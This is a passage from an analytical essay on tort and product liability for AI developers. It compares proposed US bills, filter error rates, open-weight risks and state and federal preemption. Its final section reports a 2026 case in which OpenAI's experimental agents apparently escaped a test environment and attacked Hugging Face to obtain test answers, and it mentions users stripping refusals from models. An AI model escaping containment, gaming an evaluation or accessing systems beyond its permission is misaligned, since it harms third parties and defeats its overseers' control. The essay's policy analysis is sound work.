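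The bills probably differ on how much a victim can collect from one company when both are at fault. Suppose a patient loses $10 million, and a jury puts 30% of the fault on the developer and 70% on a clinic that has since gone bankrupt. Joint and several liability normally lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one defendant. The Senate bill uses that phrase but limits it to "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", so the patient might recover only $3 million. The institute's bill lets a defendant who pays more than its share recover the excess from the others, which makes sense only if the patient can collect the full $10 million from the developer.

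The bills also differ in other ways that affect misuse cases.

| | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else alters the model | No strict liability if an unanticipated change was the sole cause | Developer must prove that the change was unforeseeable and caused the harm |
| Contracts | Cannot waive rights or unreasonably limit liability | Cannot waive claims or make others cover the developer's liability |
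| Test and safety records | No special duty to keep them | Six years; a court may hold missing records against the developer |
| Harm before enactment | Covered if the victim sues afterwards | Not covered |

The rule on alterations matters most for published weights. Under the institute's bill, a developer remains responsible for changes that it "knew or should have known the release would enable". Developers know that people remove refusals from downloaded models, so they would usually remain liable when someone does this.

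A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm even without proof of a defect, but would exempt end users and businesses that deploy the model. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release.

### The case against the bills

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has argued that liability should attach only to specific applications, not to the base models behind them. This is a serious argument because the company that builds a tutoring app, for example, chooses its customers, writes its instructions and can limit what it does, while the model's developer may know nothing about the pupils. The Third Circuit reasoned similarly when it refused to hold fertiliser suppliers responsible for what bombers did with their product.

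Tsalidis replies that frontier developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is safe. He adds that their contracts often shift liability to customers who have little ability to test the model. A tutoring company, for example, can't find out what the developer learned in unpublished tests, even if it can check pupils' ages. The comparison with fertiliser is also weaker when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer keeps control of the model after the sale.

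*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), from the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that Hawley's proposals would set back American AI and the economy. Durbin, a sponsor of the AI LEAD Act, says in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, that the bill "will force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) similarly argues that the prospect of paying for harm gives companies a reason to test before release.

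That reasoning does not justify applying the law to past harm. Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, warns that the Senate bill raises concerns about fairness and due process by covering earlier harm. A company can't retroactively redesign last year's model. The institute's bill largely avoids this objection because it covers only later harm, although the model that causes the harm may be older.

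### Benefits a developer cannot capture

Liability could also make models refuse useful requests. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, develops this objection in detail in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026). He wants courts to rely mainly on negligence, under which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and he opposes a general rule of strict liability for misuse.

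In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. In another, a tool that makes email more efficient helps a criminal spread malware. Under strict liability for misuse, both developers would have to pay for the harm, even though the abilities they offered were ordinary and useful. A general-purpose model has so many foreseeable misuses that its developer can't easily guard against them all or buy insurance for them.

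The economic problem is that the developer would bear all the costs of misuse but receive only part of the benefit of proper use. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about the safe dose of a common medicine. The answer is worth $2 to each of them, of which the developer earns 10 cents, and a few people misuse the information, causing $500,000 of harm:

$$\underbrace{\$100{,}000}_{\text{revenue}} < \underbrace{\$500{,}000}_{\text{harm}} < \underbrace{\$2{,}000{,}000}_{\text{total benefit}}$$

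Society gains from these answers, but a strictly liable developer would lose $400,000 on them and so would have a financial reason to make the chatbot refuse. Under negligence, the developer could let the chatbot keep answering without being liable, provided no reasonable safeguard would have prevented the harm. In Learned Hand's formula, the burden *B* of refusing includes the benefit that users would lose.

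Ramakrishnan discusses a reply from the legal scholars Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil, who would keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit the public. He answers that a general subsidy would not change the decision whether to answer a given question. Even with a large grant, the developer in the example would be $400,000 better off refusing. Only a subsidy for answering these particular questions would help, and he doubts that a legislature could design thousands of such subsidies.

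Others might say that a business should close if it can't pay for the harm it causes. Ramakrishnan responds that a developer would more likely stay in business but abandon certain markets, such as chatbots for the public, or certain useful abilities.

His argument is less damaging to the two main bills than to strict liability in general, because both bills require a defect and many of the institute's factors concern what was reasonable. Its companion bill requires no defect but covers only catastrophes, so it would exclude the dose and email examples. A legislature could impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous abilities, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would adopt even a narrow rule, because they have generally refused to impose that kind of liability on people who sell dangerous things rather than use them.

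Negligence law rarely covers purely financial or emotional losses, which may be all a victim suffers when a sales chatbot defrauds a customer or a companion chatbot has sexualised conversations with a child. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be a serious wrong if a person did it. The Senate bill would cover both kinds of loss by including financial injury and emotional distress in its definition of harm.

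Product liability would not cover some other risks, such as thieves stealing a model's weights or an agent escaping during internal use, because the developer has not sold anything. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy addressed part of this problem with a bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable when AI agents hack other systems (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. A week after the senators' bill, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by agents (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

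Any liability may also discourage a company from looking for dangers, because its research could become evidence against it. Ford's limited crash data already makes it harder to prove a defect in BlueCruise. The institute's bill would partly address this by letting courts count missing tests and records against the developer. Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits alone cannot solve the problem and calls for regulators or neutral experts to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

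### Defect as malfunction

Proving exactly how a company was careless can be expensive, even when its model has plainly malfunctioned. If a chatbot encourages a child to kill himself, Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. He would not extend this to every harmful outcome, because a plausible but mistaken medical diagnosis, for example, is not necessarily a malfunction.

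A more ambitious theory would define a defect in strict product liability as a malfunction. It starts from a problem with the third Restatement's rule on departures from a product's intended design. An airbag that inflates under the conditions its engineers set has followed its design, even if it hurts someone. But a chatbot's filter is meant to block harmful content, so every harmful answer that gets through could count as a departure from the design. The developer would then be strictly liable for each failure, and adding a filter could increase its liability.

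Under the theory, courts would instead apply the consumer-expectations test, which is attributed to the second Restatement. People who have been adequately warned know that filters sometimes fail, so one failure would not prove a defect.

Courts may not need this solution, since Judge Bloom rejected a similar manufacturing-defect claim against Tesla. The theory also works less well for deliberate misuse. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to plan a fraud gets what he wanted, and warning him would not protect his victim, so a court would have to decide whose expectations count.

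### Deciding what a developer should have foreseen

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people cannot reliably predict how an AI system will fail, because it sounds human but does not behave like a human. The paper also argues that the companies that could find out have little incentive to look. It therefore recommends that courts and regulators start with presumptions that put the burden on developers.

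One presumption is that people will mistakenly credit AI systems with human-like understanding. Another is that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour. A third is that nobody should use AI where its decisions could seriously harm people. Developers could rebut the second and third with evidence. They might publish detailed studies of how the model behaves, let independent testers examine it in a representative range of real uses, share the data and code behind the results, and review any new use before allowing it.

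A judge would ask whether the developer had tested for known problems, whether the tests matched real use, and whether the developer had left out unflattering results. The judge would also ask who supplied the test data, whether unpredictable behaviour could cause serious harm, and whether a person could override the system. In Rane's example of a self-driving car that hits a jaywalker, the pedestrian is not expected to know that the software may fail to recognise people who cross outside a crosswalk.

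Rane also cites the Miami Autopilot case, saying the jury was unconvinced by Tesla's attempt to blame the driver, but the jury put most of the fault on the driver. The questions about testing would still have been useful there, since a central issue was what Tesla knew about inattentive drivers.

The presumptions fit a hiring tool or a car better than a general-purpose model. A developer can test a car in representative traffic, but users of a chatbot find new uses every day, and nobody could review each one in advance. Presuming against AI wherever it could cause serious harm would also count against the medical chatbots whose benefits Ramakrishnan wants to protect, unless their developers had strong evidence. The main uncertainty in a misuse case is often what the user will do. Rane's approach is most useful where this overlaps with uncertainty about the model, as when people trust a model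 too much because it sounds human.

### State laws and federal attempts to override them

States enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Ramakrishnan lists the main ones that bear on developers' liability, and none appears to make foreseeable misuse a test for a defect. California's AB 316 stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the victim was partly at fault, so the misuse defence remains available. Another California law lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

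California's law on frontier models comes closer to the idea of foreseeable misuse, but only in its findings, where legislators wrote that developers should take care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". The law itself requires safety frameworks and incident reports, as does a similar New York law.

Congress may override some state laws. In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Such a ban could block the institute's bill, which would have courts examine how developers design and test their models. Supporters of the institute's bill could reply that it governs compensation for injuries, not development. It would be harder to argue that a state's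 ordinary product liability law, which applies to cars as well as chatbots, targets AI.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, has drafted a federal statute that distinguishes state rules on model design and testing from general laws, including the common law that judges develop in injury suits. He would preserve the general laws, but argues that a patchwork of state rules on model design and testing burdens startups and open-source projects in particular. The Senate discussion draft described in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) would impose a federal duty to prevent foreseeable harm and override certain state rules, but let states provide more protection. The AI LEAD Act would also displace only state laws that conflict with it.

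By September, Senate negotiators were discussing another draft that would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of these federal proposals appears to have become law.

### Blocking or recalling a model

There appears to be no detailed American proposal to give a regulator recall powers over AI models like those NHTSA has over cars. The September draft comes closest. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that companies would have to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks" and that the government could seek to block the release of certain models, with federal courts involved. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also gain power to demand proof that developers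 were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

Blocking a release prevents harm that testers have already identified, while a recall deals with harm that appears only after millions of people have used a product, as with the crashes that led to the Autopilot recall. The September draft also concerns catastrophes, so it would probably not cover a chatbot that harms vulnerable teenagers one at a time.

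The AI LEAD Act could produce something like a recall through the courts. The US attorney general or a state attorney general could ask a federal judge to order a developer to change its model. But the official would first have to win a lawsuit, and would not have the engineers or crash-reporting system that NHTSA has. If the developer had published the model's weights, no order could retrieve every copy.

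## What carries over to general-purpose AI

NHTSA could treat the misuse of Autopilot as a defect for five reasons. Tesla had said where and how drivers should use the system, and the agency had a record of crashes. The car could monitor the driver's behaviour, other carmakers sold similar systems with stronger controls, and Tesla could change its own controls with a software update. Some of these conditions also hold for general-purpose AI models, depending largely on who runs the model.

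| | Autopilot in 2024 | A chatbot on the developer's servers | A model with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated proper use | Certain roads, with an attentive driver | Almost any task, minus a list of bans | Licence terms, if any |
| Record of harm | 956 crashes reviewed | Mostly in the developer's own files | Very little |
| Behaviour to monitor | Hands on the wheel, sometimes eyes | Requests and answers | Nothing, once someone runs a private copy |
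| Peers | Other Level 2 systems | Other chatbots | Other published models |
| Fix | Update that reached 98.8% of cars | Update that reaches every user | New version that users can ignore |

### Proper use and hidden purposes

A driver who used Autosteer on a road with cross traffic was outside the limits in Tesla's manual, and an investigator could confirm that from a map. The terms for a general-purpose model mostly prohibit using it for certain purposes, and an investigator often can't determine a user's purpose from the model's output.

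The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) illustrate this in *AI safety is not a model property* with phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But such an email may say only that a project deadline is close and that the details are attached, which an honest colleague could also write. The harm is in the attachment, which the model isn't given, so to reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Harmless-looking misuse raises the same difficulty, since the text of an essay question doesn't show whether it is somebody's homework.

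A company that builds a product on the model can state a much narrower intended use. If a bank's customer-service chatbot starts giving dieting advice, a court can compare that advice with the bank's description of the product. The argument from misuse of a car therefore applies more easily to the finished product than to the model it is built on.

### Who keeps the record of harm

Car crashes leave wreckage and police reports, and NHTSA could order carmakers to send it more information. Fraud victims, by contrast, rarely learn whether an AI model wrote the message that fooled them. The EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models require some incident reports, but mainly for the most capable models.

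Some developers publish reports on accounts they have closed for misuse. These reports are useful, but they cover only the misuse that the company caught. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no reliable evidence on how well developers' monitoring for misuse worked, because developers disclosed so little.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, about a third. The incidents involved OpenAI's own tests, not misuse by customers, and the two counts may define an incident differently. Still, the figures suggest that a regulator relying on public disclosures would see only part of the record, as NHTSA did with Ford's crashes.

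A company that runs its own chatbot knows how many conversations it handles, whereas NHTSA had no complete count of use when it compared crash rates in 2017. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning covers its whole customer base, and NHTSA had no comparable estimate for distracted Autopilot drivers. But OpenAI's estimate measures how many users are in distress, not how often the chatbot fails. To apply the *Wheels* test, someone would have to read a sample of those users' conversations and decide how often the chatbot had responded badly.

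### What a developer can see

A car can try to measure a driver's inattention directly, although a steering-wheel sensor does this poorly. A chatbot developer can read a user's whole request and still not know how the user plans to use the answer.

The difficulty varies with the kind of misuse. A teenager in distress may reveal the danger in the conversation, and OpenAI's software allegedly flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages. A model needs no context to refuse sexual images of children, because no purpose makes them acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor first treated sexual images made without consent as a similar exception, then withdrew the point after a reader objected that a model lacks information about whether the person pictured has consented. They still think refusing to generate any nudes is worthwhile, because users lose much less than they would if a model refused to write emails.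 The EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes depends on consent, so many providers will probably refuse to make any sexual images of identifiable people.

Developers can learn more by watching accounts over time. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a reviewer who can look at hundreds of requests from one account has much more evidence than a filter that judges each request alone. The reviewer may also be able to work backwards from an actual attack. Tesla similarly counted a driver's strikes before suspending him. But this kind of review often catches a fraudster only after he has found his first victims. It also requires a company to look through private conversations, which is more intrusive than measuring the force on a steering wheel.

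### Comparing one model with another

Chatbots are easier to compare than cars in one respect, because a tester can send the same thousand requests to each chatbot. The test should include legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get the best score.

But comparing companies reveals little if they all have the same weakness. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. A developer that does the same is not an outlier, but its safeguards may still be inadequate. Several carmakers besides Tesla relied on steering-wheel force in 2017, and the NTSB still criticised the method.

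Another way to assess a model is to compare the harm people can do with it to the harm they could already do without it. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference marginal risk. They and other researchers judged that publishing model weights added little risk from automated searches for software weaknesses, but substantial risk from sexual images made without consent. The judgement about software weaknesses is now too old to rely on. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems by themselves, although they ran on experimental models that the public could not download.

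### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that runs its own model can fix it faster than any carmaker can fix its cars, because a change to the filters reaches every user at once and no owner has to install it. xAI restricted Grok's image editing within weeks of the first reports. But the same speed lets a developer correct a dangerous behaviour without telling the public that it existed. For a similar reason, NHTSA questioned Tesla about two updates that it had left out of its recall.

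Developers cannot force an update to a model whose weights they have published. They can release a safer version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one, but copies that people have already downloaded will keep working. People who keep the old version are also more likely to be misusing it. Most Tesla owners had no reason to avoid the Autopilot update, but someone who uses a model for fraud has a strong reason to keep the version that helps him.

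The developer therefore has to make the important decisions before release. It should test the model as a misuser will have it, with the filters removed and the refusals trained away. In that condition, a model that never learned a dangerous skill is safer than one that learned the skill and was then trained to refuse. The developer could also offer the model on its own servers first, spend some months studying how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if what it finds is reassuring.

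Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that publishing weights makes as much difference as many people think, because they expect most defences against misuse to lie outside the model. They accept that being able to monitor requests is a notable advantage of closed models. They propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That would cover a business that rents out access to a downloaded model, but not a person who runs one at home.

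Whether it is reasonable to publish a model's weights depends on the worst thing people could do with the model. Published weights let outside researchers study a model and small companies adapt it cheaply, and those benefits may easily outweigh the risk of more spam. But if the model could give real help with a biological weapon, one of the strongest arguments against publishing the weights is that nobody can withdraw them afterward.

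### If everything is foreseeable

Lawyers for a developer can object that if a product can do almost anything, every misuse is foreseeable, so a foreseeability test excludes nothing. Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, made an early version of this point about a draft of the AI Act that would have required developers of general models to assess and manage the models' risks. Hacker thought developers would have to map thousands of potential high-risk uses, including "almost every imaginable high-risk scenario on the planet", though customers would adopt only a fraction of them.

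The number of users makes the objection stronger. The judges in *Wheels* could dismiss a handful of grossly overloaded trucks. But ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, so something that only one user in a million tries would still happen 800 times a week, which is hard to call unforeseeable.

But foreseeability did not rule out much in the car cases either. NHTSA called the misuse of Autopilot foreseeable in both investigations, but only the second led to a recall. In practice, liability is limited mostly by how severe the harm is and whether the maker left out a safeguard that was worth its cost.

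A developer can answer those questions without imagining every scheme, by grouping misuses according to the harm they cause and the measures that would prevent it. One set of safeguards, for example, may work against many kinds of fraud. The EU's Code of Practice does something similar by naming four risks that every assessment must include. Hacker thought it sensible to limit the heaviest duties to the most important models, and the final Act roughly did that with its category of systemic risk.

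This reply has a drawback for developers. A judge can dismiss a case early if the harm was unforeseeable or the company owed no duty, as happened in the fertiliser suits. But whether safeguards were adequate is a question for experts and usually a jury, so a small company may settle a case it would have won. Hacker suggests safe harbours, which protect a company that meets a standard set in advance, and wants lawmakers to define them in numbers where possible. A numerical standard would help, but no single number could suit every kind of misuse.

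### A filter that is right 95% of the time

In an invented example, a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its filter stops 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest:

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 100 \text{ harmful requests: } 95 \text{ stopped, } 5 \text{ missed}$$

$$9{,}999{,}900 \times 0.01 \approx 100{,}000 \text{ legitimate requests refused}$$

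The filter refuses more than 1,000 legitimate requests for every harmful one it stops, even though its error rates sound low. Harmful requests are so rare that the 1% of legitimate requests it wrongly refuses far outnumber them.

Suppose that each wrongful refusal wastes 10 cents' worth of someone's time, or about $10,000 a day in total. The filter is worth having if the harmful requests it stops would have done more damage than that, which means an average of at least

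$$\frac{\$10{,}000}{95} \approx \$105 \text{ per harmful request}$$

The developer could add a second filter that stops four of the five remaining harmful requests and refuses another 1% of the legitimate ones. This would cost about $9,900 a day, so it is worth adding only if the average harm per harmful request exceeds roughly $2,500. The table applies both thresholds to three levels of severity. The averages include the many harmful requests that lead to no harm.

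| Average harm per request | Prevented by the first filter each day | Still getting through | Reasonable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20, such as spam | $1,900 | $100 | No filter |
| $1,000, such as fraud | $95,000 | $5,000 | One filter |
| $1 million, such as help with a major attack | $95 million | $5 million | Both filters, and probably more |

The same filter is excessive for spam, reasonable for fraud and inadequate for major attacks. In the last case, one request a day gets past even the second filter, at an expected cost of $1 million. The developer would have good reason to offer that ability only to customers whose identities it has checked, or not to offer it at all.

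Some wrongful refusals are worse than the small nuisance assumed in the calculation, such as when a parent asks about a child's medicine and gets no answer. A developer should use a higher figure for the harm of wrongful refusals on such topics, and the filter then has to prevent more harm to be worth having.

The 95% figure also applies to requests, not to people. If every rewording had a separate 5% chance of getting through, a person who tried 14 times would succeed more often than not:

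$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$$

If the developer closed the account at the third refusal, his chance of success would fall to about 14%. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from each refusal, and a determined person can open another account. Still, the difference shows why a court should look at account monitoring as well as the filter. A developer that ignores repeated refusals resembles Tesla in the Miami case, where the car had locked the driver out 23 times but he could always start again.

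The same error rates would be much easier to accept in a car. Suppose a camera monitors 1,000 drivers, 100 of whom have looked away for too long. It alerts 95 of those 100, along with 9 of the 900 attentive drivers, so more than nine in ten alerts are correct. The nine attentive drivers hear an unnecessary chime and keep driving, whereas a chatbot user who is wrongly refused doesn't get an answer. Carmakers therefore have less excuse for leaving out a good camera than AI developers have for leaving out a strict filter.

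Developers can copy part of this by responding less drastically when they are unsure. A chatbot could ask what the user is trying to do, give general information without the risky details, or answer and mark the account for review. Mistakes would then burden honest users less. A dishonest user can lie when asked, so these milder responses are better suited to requests that risk moderate harm than to those that risk catastrophic harm.

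### Regulating uses instead of models

A second objection is that harm depends on how people use a model, so the law should regulate only particular uses. Hacker gives the example of a general model that companies build into 1,000 applications, only one of which is high-risk. He argues that classing the whole model as high-risk would impose potentially prohibitive costs on its developer and disadvantage the model against narrower AI systems that do the same harmless work. He would apply strict liability only where a company uses the model for a specific high-risk purpose.

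Hacker would still expose the developer to liability. In a high-risk use, an injured person could claim the whole loss from either the developer or the company that deployed the model. The two companies would agree between themselves who was responsible for what. For example, a deployer that paid for harm caused by the developer's skewed training data could recover the money from the developer. For other uses, courts would presume a defect and let the developer rebut the presumption. Developers would face considerably more liability than under Andrew Ng's proposal to leave the base model unregulated.

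Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar view from the technical side. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about general biology, so a model certain not to help him would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context himself. They recommend putting most defences where attacks arrive, for example by using email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

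The argument is convincing for phishing emails but less convincing as a general rule. O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the finished system or the setting where people use it, and that ruling out either kind in advance is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already acknowledged that testing and training models for safety is useful, and that their argument applies less strongly to accidents. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, the context is in the conversation and nobody has hidden it from the model.

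AI agents weaken the argument further. In the phishing example, the criminal gets an innocent-looking email from the model and prepares the malicious attachment himself. If he gives the whole job to an agent, it handles the attachment too, so the model has the information it needs to refuse. He can still divide the work among several accounts, but then he loses some of the agent's convenience.

Responsibility could instead go to whoever can prevent the harm most easily, a principle that Narayanan and Kapoor also mention. An email provider is probably best placed to stop phishing. The company behind a homework app can check its pupils' ages. If a model's outputs encourage self-harm in every app that uses it, the developer can correct that once, while hundreds of app companies would each have to work around it. Under this approach, regulating uses is enough for only some harms.

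Defences outside the model also place a burden on people. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people can no longer trust realistic photos or videos and must all learn to check what they see. They think developers should bear some of this burden because they profit from the beneficial uses, but in 2024 they saw no legal tool that would make developers do so. The EU's Product Liability Directive now provides one for injuries. It doesn't cover a general loss of trust in photographs, and it is hard to see how any claim for damages could.

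### Harm without a misuser

In the examples so far, a person misused the product, whether a careless driver, a thief or someone typing a request. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, did not involve misuse by a customer. OpenAI was running experimental models itself, to evaluate them on cybersecurity tasks, when agents running on the models reached the internet and attacked the platform. Xinhua reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. According to Hugging Face, they were apparently trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and they accessed five customer datasets.

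California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them without proper oversight, in an environment they could break out of. It also alleges that during training and experiments, OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards that it includes in its released models. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

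The complaint also describes OpenAI's models as unpredictable while claiming that the attack was foreseeable. Both can be true. OpenAI might have been unable to predict which company its agents would attack, or how, and still have known that agents with strong hacking skills might break out of a weak enclosure. Under New Mexico's instruction on foreseeable misuse, a plaintiff likewise need not show that the maker foresaw the exact injury.

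In some ways, this case resembles the car cases more closely than misuse of a chatbot does. OpenAI had set a clear rule that the agents should stay inside the test environment. It could observe what they did there and didn't have to guess at a stranger's intentions. Stronger isolation might have slowed OpenAI's research, but it wouldn't have meant refusing any requests from the public.

California could not easily bring an ordinary product claim over a model that OpenAI was still testing. The state relies instead on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. It argues in part that OpenAI misled the public by saying it ran such tests under strict control. A coalition of attorneys general described the events a little differently. According to the Pennsylvania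 Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. If that were accurate, a product claim might be easier, but California says that containment failed.

California is asking for a court order to make OpenAI change its practices, the return of improperly obtained money, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. How much that comes to depends on what a judge counts as a violation. If it were each of the 80 incidents, the total would be

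$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000$$

which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court order would matter far more. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, said at a press conference that tools like OpenAI's have "enormous potential" but that companies must develop them safely, according to Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*.

OpenAI acknowledged in an August report that its models had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. It said that the incident had not affected its own customers' data or services, and that it was isolating its tests more strictly, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. After California sued, a spokesperson said the company had also commissioned and published an independent report and notified the organisations affected. The state's lawyers allege that OpenAI was much less open, answering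 subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

In a statement to CNBC, the spokesperson also complained that the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). This objection has some support. Days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that agents from these companies caused other incidents without human control, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

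General Motors won *X-Cars* partly by showing that its cars skidded no more than others, and OpenAI may hope for a similar comparison. But any car can skid on ice, however well designed, whereas OpenAI has already described several ways to contain its agents better. Its statement could also be used against it, because if every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. It would do better to argue that its precautions were reasonable given what it knew at the time, and much of the evidence on that is in its own records.
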